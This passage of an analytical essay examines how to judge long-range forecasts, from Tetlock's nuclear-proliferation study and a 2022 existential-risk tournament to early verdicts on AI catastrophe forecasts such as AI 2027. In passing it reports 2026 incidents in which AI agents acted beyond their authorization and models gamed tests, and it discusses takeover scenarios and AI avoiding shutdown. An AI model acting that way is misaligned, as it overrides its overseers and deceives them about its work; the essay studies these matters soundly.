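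Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others were precise but still hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers found two sources that gave substantially different figures, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

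Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time has done well if they were 50 per cent confident in each, but badly if they were 90 per cent confident. Muehlhauser could also rarely compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the current trend, so he could not tell whether a good score reflected skill or easy questions. One forecast he considered precise enough to judge, from 1972, gives the same carbon dioxide figure for 2000 as *The Limits to Growth*. The figure was close, but without a probability or a range we cannot tell whether it was as accurate as the forecasters expected.

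Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with supporters listing old forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing famous failures. *The Limits to Growth* could go on either list, depending on whether the writer picks its carbon dioxide figure or its population figure of seven billion.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

A better test needs precise questions and enough time to check the answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock put such questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last of their 25-year forecasts could be checked in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

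Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Some participants specialised in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country.

Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table compares the average scores with the scores from always predicting no change.

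| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: "no change" | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists were slightly more accurate than the generalists at five years and still more accurate at 25. When they put the chance above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the generalists, so they weren't simply raising false alarms. Specialists on borders had no advantage over any period, and errors on borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear questions. This is some of the best evidence that an early advantage can last for decades, and it also shows that expertise can help much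 more in one subject than in another.

The evidence that early accuracy predicts later accuracy is weaker than the table suggests, because the early and late scores overlap. The forecasts were cumulative, so anyone who in 1997 expected Pakistan to test a bomb within five years got credit for the 1998 tests at 5, 10 and 25 years. The nuclear results also depend on only three countries whose status changed: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they concede that the period was calm.

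They also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to a hundred years. On that curve, the nuclear specialists still do better than someone who always answers 50 per cent and so scores 0.25. But the curve is based on only three time horizons, and 0.25 is easy to beat when events are rare. Always answering "no change" would have scored 0.12 over 25 years, which is better.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, an event much closer to the kind of catastrophe people want to forecast.

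| Within | Nuclear specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower figures, scored better. The two groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same, so preferring the specialists' forecasts because of their better record would make little difference.

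Their better score also depends on a single outcome. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. Even if the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, there would have been a 28 per cent chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years. A study like this can show whether skill lasts when the events are common enough to count, but it can't show who is right about an event that has never happened.

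### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect short-range accuracy directly with views about catastrophe. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Those records cover short periods, and Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the project that made superforecasters famous were about events only one to six months away.

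*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and finally joined mixed groups and revised their answers. The questions covered periods from the next few years to 2100. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

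The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by then. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each side had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover standard language-model tests of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and comprehension of long texts.

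| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models probably lies behind all four, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. One such outcome favours the experts' view by between two and four to one.

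The climate experts were more overoptimistic about green technology than the superforecasters were. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by about twice as much. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate and the climate experts' less so.

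Across all 38 questions, the two sides were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both sides did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or variables that change slowly. A good score on such questions is little evidence of skill.

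The institute then checked whether people with better short-range accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with them. This rules out a strong link between measured accuracy and views of the risk, but not a weak one, because even with all 169 people a correlation of up to about 0.15 would be hard to tell from zero. Scores from so few questions are also noisy, which tends to hide any real connection.

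The superforecasters' errors about AI progress weaken the case for a low estimate of AI risk only if that estimate depended on slow progress. Some forecasters may have given a low estimate because they expected powerful AI to be controllable whenever it arrived. The errors don't undermine that reasoning, because an AI system's test scores are weak evidence of whether people can control it.

Early scoring can also favour forecasters who expected an event to happen soon. For the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted when an AI would win gold, and the institute could score their answers in 2025 only because an AI had reached that level. If AI systems had kept failing, forecasters who expected a long wait would not yet have received credit. A fair running score would also reward them for each year in which the event did not happen.

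The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight, though 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

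### Predicting other forecasters

The tournament's organisers could offer prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, but 2100 is too far off for a prize to work as an incentive. For the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the organiser divides good forecasters into two groups, and each person tries to match the other group's median answer. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully has to research it too in order to predict their answer.

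The method could fail if all the forecasters gave an easy answer instead of doing the research. Suppose three people are asked how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. All three could write "zero" without thinking and win. Karger and colleagues reply that this stops working once the forecasters know that at least one of them will do the research regardless. They would also keep the groups' membership secret to stop friends from coordinating their answers.

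In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about things such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy and a second for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, while a third had prizes awarded at random. Errors were measured in standard deviations from the third group's average, with lower numbers better. The median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for people rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the third group. On a second measure, which took account of the whole range of values people gave, rewarding people for matching the panel worked slightly less well than rewarding them for accuracy.

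So reciprocal scoring can make people try about as hard as a prize for accuracy does. But the outcomes were less than four weeks away, and the superforecasters on the panel were very good at such questions, with a median of −0.87. Matching their forecasts was therefore a good way to get close to the truth. Nobody knows whether it would also be a good way for questions about 2100.

The method also rewards people for sharing the panel's mistakes. A participant in the 2022 tournament might have privately given AI a 30 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025. If her prize had depended on matching the superforecasters, and she had guessed their view correctly, she would have done best to write about 2 per cent. Most of the superforecasters were biased in the same direction on AI progress, although Karger and colleagues argue that this is unlikely among forecasters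 with strong records.

A more modest use is for questions that waiting will not answer. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen forecasters estimate how many American lives various Covid-19 policies would save. Asking what would have happened if the growth trends of 1970 had continued is the same kind of problem. They point out that simply asking how many people will die *if* the government requires masks can mislead. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with the rule than without it. Karger and colleagues therefore asked forecasters to assume that the policy starts at once and everything else stays the same.

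The method's inventors, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it is worthwhile even if it helps only with forecasts one to five years ahead. For a forecast decades ahead, it can show what careful people believe and discourage careless answers, but it cannot show that those beliefs are right.

### Signs agreed in advance

The other substitute for waiting is for the two sides to agree beforehand on early events that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt with 22 people. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would shift their estimates the most.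 One of the strongest was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither side moved far during the study, and the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of twenty. The arithmetic of updating helps to explain why. Suppose both sides agree that some sign is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If the sign appears, the concerned group should move from 20 to 71 per cent and the sceptics from 0.12 to about 1.2 per cent. Both have responded to the evidence in the same way, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To move a sceptic from 0.12 to 20 per cent, the sign would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it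 isn't.

Agreed signs are still useful because they make people commit in advance to how they will respond whether or not the sign appears. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, gives a sign a one-in-four chance of appearing, and says she would go up to 35 per cent if it did. To be consistent, she must go down to 15 per cent if it doesn't, so she can't dismiss the sign as irrelevant when it fails to appear. Each side has also said in advance how much the early event should count as evidence for the later one.

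The signs cannot show that the agreed link is correct. Both sides might agree that self-copying AI would be a very bad sign, and both might be mistaken. An agreed sign can make the early part of an argument testable, but the step from there to catastrophe still has to be judged by the reasons for believing it.

A tally taken before the deadline is also likely to mislead. A question about whether a sign will appear by 2030 can be answered "yes" at any time before then, but "no" only once the deadline passes, which in October 2026 is still more than three years away. The signs settled so far can therefore include only those that appeared, so counting them may make the concerned side look better than it will in the end.

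## Early verdicts on forecasts of AI catastrophe

By late 2026 some people had called forecasts of AI catastrophe refuted and others had called them vindicated, although most of the dates in the forecasts had not arrived. *The Limits to Growth* had the same reception. The AI forecasts take at least three forms: a conditional forecast without a date, a dated scenario, and a probability over a long period. An event that refutes one form may be irrelevant to another.

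### A condition, a date and a probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their forecast in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. In the text they limit the claim to systems built with something like today's techniques and understanding. The title has a condition but no date. Soares sounds more urgent in interviews. "We've run out of time", he said of technical safeguards in The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). That is a judgement about how long people have to prepare, so a year without a catastrophe doesn't contradict it.

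The book's forecast would be false if someone built a superintelligence by such methods and people went on living alongside it. If nobody builds one, the forecast is untested. The title gives no time limit for everyone's death, so anyone judging the forecast after a superintelligence was built would have to decide how long to wait before calling it false.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a story about the near future, told in dated episodes, that they said "represents our best guess". Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates first its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending the AI systems wipe out humanity, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control of them.

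The authors thought 2027 was a likely year for the takeoff, but not more likely than not. Eli Lifland, one of the five, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives an event an even chance of happening. Co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, and that 2027 was only the single most likely year. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecaster also allows for many much later dates. If 2027 passes without the takeoff, the story's timing will be wrong, but Kokotajlo had given that outcome more than an even chance.

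Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems under control, made the third kind of forecast in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. His forecast has a date and no condition, so he could not call it untested if governments halted AI development. But humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove him wrong, because someone who put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent would also have expected humanity to survive.

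| Forecast | Condition | Horizon | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Someone builds superintelligence by methods like today's | None | People survive alongside such a system |
| *AI 2027* | Unclear until August 2026, then no deliberate slowdown | Takeoff during 2027, catastrophe from about 2030 | The dates pass at full speed without the events |
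| Hubinger | None | About 2036 | Survival, but only slightly |

Other public figures give a probability without a date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99 per cent from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose estimate is for a "catastrophic outcome". The three estimates may not be about the same event. As Axios reports them, none has a time limit, so no number of years without a catastrophe could count against them.

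### Verdicts of failure

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post the next day, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) has the full text. Sacks took the warnings to predict that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He said that instead the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths.

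Sacks had a point about the rivals. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but its authors later judged the real lead among the top American companies to be no more than two months. This is modest evidence against a future in which one company pulls far ahead. But the scenario set its takeoff in 2027, so the absence of one in August 2025 was to be expected whether or not the scenario was right. The race also has no bearing on the book's forecast, which applies to "anyone". Sacks added that the race was dynamic and "this could change". His evidence supports that caution much better than it supports his opening sentence.

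His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, saying that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, was "now effectively proven wrong". But nobody could have proved in 2025 that something would not happen in 2027. In December, El Louadi (2025) judged in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that both the scenario and the book had failed, eight months after the scenario appeared and less than three months after the book did. He read both as claims about the next decade, but more than nine years of that decade were left. If he was wrong to read the book that way, it gave no date by which its forecast should have come true.

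These verdicts came just after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing, and while investors were talking about an AI bubble. MIT Technology Review therefore asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety whether they had changed their minds. In the article's opening, which its author reprinted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, most said their timelines had lengthened slightly, and none of those quoted gave up the warning. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said AGI would deserve a great deal of work even if it were 30 years away.

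Russell's reply is sound for a conditional forecast such as the book's, but it doesn't help anyone who has named a year, as several people had. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, told The Atlantic in the same month as Sacks's post, "We're two years away from something we could lose control over." His two years end in August 2027. Supporters who use such dates to create urgency can't dismiss them as inessential when they pass. The people interviewed had also built careers on the warning, so their steadiness shows commitment but is little evidence that they were right.

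### "AI expert delays timeline"

In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reprinted a Guardian article, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said much the same.

The reports drew on the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario. The model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group replied on 27 January that the press had misunderstood. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the group said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

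The press was right that the forecasts had moved later, and the forecasters agree that their timelines lengthened during 2025. But the three to five years is the difference between two models' dates, and the forecasters had never simply adopted the output of either model. The old model's date for a "superhuman coder" was December 2028. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, and in February 2026 his estimate for full coding automation was the early 2030s, so his estimate had moved much less than the model's date. The headlines also reported a later date for automated programming as a later date for human extinction, which would come several steps after it.

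The dates then moved back. The table gives Kokotajlo's median dates for an "automated coder", which the AI Futures Project defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The April figures come from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August figure comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

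| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all expected a more advanced milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", to arrive in 2027. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

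The group does well under the rule for moving a predicted date. It explains each change, has moved its dates in both directions, and publishes its 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates. It has not yet missed a predicted takeoff, because 2027 has not come. Still, planners can't rely much on a median that shifts by two years within eight months, even if every shift was reasonable.

### How the authors graded themselves

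Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own assessment, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, on 12 February 2026. They measured how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario, so a quantity that changed half as fast as the scenario predicted had a pace of 50 per cent. They averaged the results for several categories and got between 58 and 66 per cent, which they summarised as roughly 65 per cent.

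Some of the individual results were far from the average:

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

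The test score rose 2.5 points from 72, while the scenario had expected a rise of 13. The authors also found that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps in the size of the largest training run, but that the speed-up AI gives to AI research was well behind the scenario. One of them explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that this last result came mostly from lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025.

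The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages accurate. As predicted, AI agents that could use a computer to order food or book travel appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. Some of these passages were easy to get right. The authors admit that their account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

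The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Taking the 15 predictions individually instead of by category gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower, category-based figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress than what the systems can do. Their reason is good, and it is more believable because it favours the less flattering figure.

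The baseline matters as much. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI systems complete successfully 80 per cent of the time. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace that the authors' 2025 model actually implied, but at 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The first figure is the better test of the model, but the second is a fairer measure of the forecast because readers saw that graph.

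To turn a pace into a date, the authors stretch the scenario's calendar from its starting point in April 2025:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

With coding automation at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year, the formula gives these dates:

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 65 per cent | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
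| 75 per cent | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 90 per cent | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The formula assumes that the story is right about the order and spacing of events and wrong only about speed. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the dates for a 65 per cent pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In July they added a note that the pace was "more like 75%", and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90 per cent. The two assessments are not directly comparable, because the group had meanwhile dropped older predictions from the calculation, though progress may well have sped up. The dropped predictions included those for mid-2025 test scores, which had done badly, and late-2025 computing power, which had done fairly well. The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which had hardly risen in the chosen survey. The group also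 marked its mid-2026 section as more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

### What the pace figure measures

The pace figure is based almost entirely on measures of capability and money. None of them measures whether people are losing control of AI systems, which happens later in the scenario than the point the real world has reached. The grading therefore tests only the scenario's growth phase, just as the comparisons of World3 with data tested only the growth phase of that model.

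It would be hard to add a measure of how well developers control their AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain tells the government that its model is "aligned", meaning that it will refuse malicious requests, but the company's own researchers wonder how deep that alignment goes. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that nobody can grade such a claim until something goes badly wrong.

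Even the capability scores separate the two sides less well than they seem to. Someone may expect AGI to be far off because she thinks test scores will rise slowly, or because she thinks high scores mean little in real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the second reason as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. A rapid rise in scores counts against the first reason but not the second.

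### Verdicts of vindication

The first claims that *AI 2027* had been right came within six months of its publication. *Checking in on AI-2027* called its predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and about one month behind schedule. The writer conceded that these predictions were the easiest to verify. They were also less accurate than he thought, judging by the authors' own mark for the programming test.

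Supporters also point to Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and Alexander jokes that he "got it all right" before listing the exceptions. American controls on chip exports to China came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. His impressive record on these hard questions is a reason to take his forecasts of AI capabilities seriously. But it includes no case of a machine escaping human control, so it can't show how well he judges that risk.

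More direct evidence about control came in 2026, when AI agents from more than one company acted beyond their authorization, in some cases against outside organisations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats this as support for parts of the theory, because some models had prioritized scoring well on tests over what their designers wanted. The incidents also cast doubt on Sacks's claim that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, although an agent that seeks a high score is pursuing a goal its training gave it.

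The less likely the incidents would be if the warnings were wrong, the more they should raise a reader's confidence in the warnings. But people who expect engineers to solve the problem also expect accidents along the way. Suppose a reader thinks such incidents are 90 per cent likely if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and 60 per cent likely if it would not. If she first put the chance that it would be uncontrollable at 20 per cent, she should now put it at 27 per cent. The incidents show that anyone who said AI agents would reliably stay within their instructions was wrong. They fall well short of showing that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and according to Axios the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

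### November 2026

On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic that changed many people's forecasts. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. By that measure, the real world was five months ahead of the scenario. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

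In February, AI's contribution to research had been among the scenario's weakest predictions. Nine months later it was the strongest, largely because of one report from METR, so the quantity may not have been well measured in either month. Less than three months before the report, even the group's most aggressive model had given so large an effect by November a less than 4 per cent chance. If METR is right, the model failed badly, and this counts against it even though it underestimated the effect rather than exaggerating it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and discuss possible reasons.

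Outsiders can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report as commercially sensitive. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI released fuller data of its own that month and found only a small increase on a similar measure.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then had doubts. He calculated that if AI's help alone explained the acceleration, each researcher would have to be working about seven times as fast. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, they typically answered that they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. Tadepalli thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the rest. He adds that Google's return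 to the front of the race is evidence for the best part of Sacks's argument, that no one company is locking in a lead.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the *AI 2027* scenario with how AI performs on real research work inside AI companies. AI systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts, so the gap was widening. Rapid exponential growth could still close it in a few years, because a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

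Tadepalli's most important objection is about which step the evidence tests. The path to catastrophe has several, and the evidence is spread very unevenly among them:

| Step | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Disputed: about a doubling of progress at Anthropic, a small increase at OpenAI |
| Faster research leads to superintelligence | No direct evidence |
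| People cannot control a superintelligence | Incidents involving much weaker systems |
| Losing control leads to extinction | Arguments only |

People with long timelines mostly dispute the second step, from automated AI research to superintelligence. They expect progress to slow when AI has to learn fields where data are scarce and results are hard to check. METR's report is about equally probable whether or not they are right, so it provides almost no evidence on that question. It does provide evidence about whether AI can automate AI research, but readers who concluded from it that superintelligence would follow were assuming the disputed step.

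### If someone slows down

In August the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts were conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, but its published materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. The group's earlier forecasts can therefore be read as either predictions or conditional forecasts. The change was fair because the group made it openly and before any takeoff date had passed.

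Lifland and colleagues now assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which gives supporters a way to excuse a failed forecast. They call for such a slowdown in the same post. If governments or companies respond, the forecast may help prevent what it predicts, and an uneventful 2027 won't show whether it was right. Even if companies pause for only a few weeks, a supporter could claim that the condition had failed. A simple safeguard would be to excuse only as much delay as the slowdown caused, so that a three-month pause moves a date from December 2027 to March 2028 and no further.

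New safeguards would affect the three forecasts differently. If researchers learned to control superintelligence by methods unlike today's, the book's condition would not be met and its forecast would remain untested. *AI 2027* already includes an ending in which people keep control, so this success would match one of the outcomes it describes. Hubinger's figure is unconditional, so it has to account for the chance that safeguards succeed.

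### What the quiet years have shown

No catastrophe had happened by late November 2026, but this was weak evidence about whether any of the three forecasts was wrong. The book's condition had not been met. *AI 2027* places the danger later, and Alexander wrote that AI might move against people "as early as 2030". Only about two months of the decade in Hubinger's forecast had passed.

The group's August forecasts show when the absence of an automated coder will start to count as evidence against them. A reader might begin with even odds between Kokotajlo's dates being right and no automated coder arriving for many decades. By the updating formula, her confidence in his dates should fall to 33 per cent if there is no automated coder by November 2027, his median, and to 9 per cent if there is still none by April 2030, his 90 per cent date. Lifland's 90 per cent date is October 2070. He may be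 right to be so unsure, but his forecast will be very hard to refute in his lifetime.

The November forecasts can be checked sooner. If AI cannot do all white-collar work by the start of 2028, the result would favour the forecaster who said 35 per cent over the one who said 65 by nearly two to one, since the first gave that outcome a 65 per cent chance and the second only 35. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. He should say what probability he meant, because if neither has happened by the end of May 2027, that would be serious evidence against him if he meant 50 per cent and almost none if he meant 5.

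Sceptics have made dated predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". It deserves credit for putting this in writing in advance. But it gave no measure of "meaningfully", so both sides could already claim that the November evidence proves them right on the second prediction.

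### Can anyone check such a probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should use a probability in their decisions only if it has a sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of millions of earlier drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid because they understand how asteroids move. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that extinction by AI has no record of similar cases and no tested theory, so any probability given for it is only the forecaster's own judgement expressed as a number.

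On this view, forecasters with good records can't fill the gap, because scoring hardly penalises errors about rare events. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent a decade and another at 1 per cent. A decade without extinction has a probability of 90 per cent on the first estimate and 99 per cent on the second, so it favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. It would take more than 300 years without extinction to reach odds of 20 to 1. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of the risk by 2100, which also supports the objection.

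Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a private hunch is not such a reason, even when it comes from a distinguished expert. Some of the people who offer probability estimates would partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of doom at 10 to 20 per cent, yet he told CNN that anyone giving such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

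*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers an alternative forecast, in which AI changes the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. It also predicts that people will keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, and it favours policies that make society more resilient whatever the level of risk. The critics whom *Mother Jones* described in November 2026 similarly think AI may surpass people in many fields without a runaway intelligence explosion.

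This outlook is also a long-range forecast and should be judged by the same standards. Rising test scores don't refute it, since it concerns how fast people put AI to use. The short tasks that Naam found inside OpenAI and Google fit it well, but a doubling of progress at Anthropic, if others confirm it, fits it less well. It is too early to know whether this outlook or any of its rivals is right about the next thirty years.

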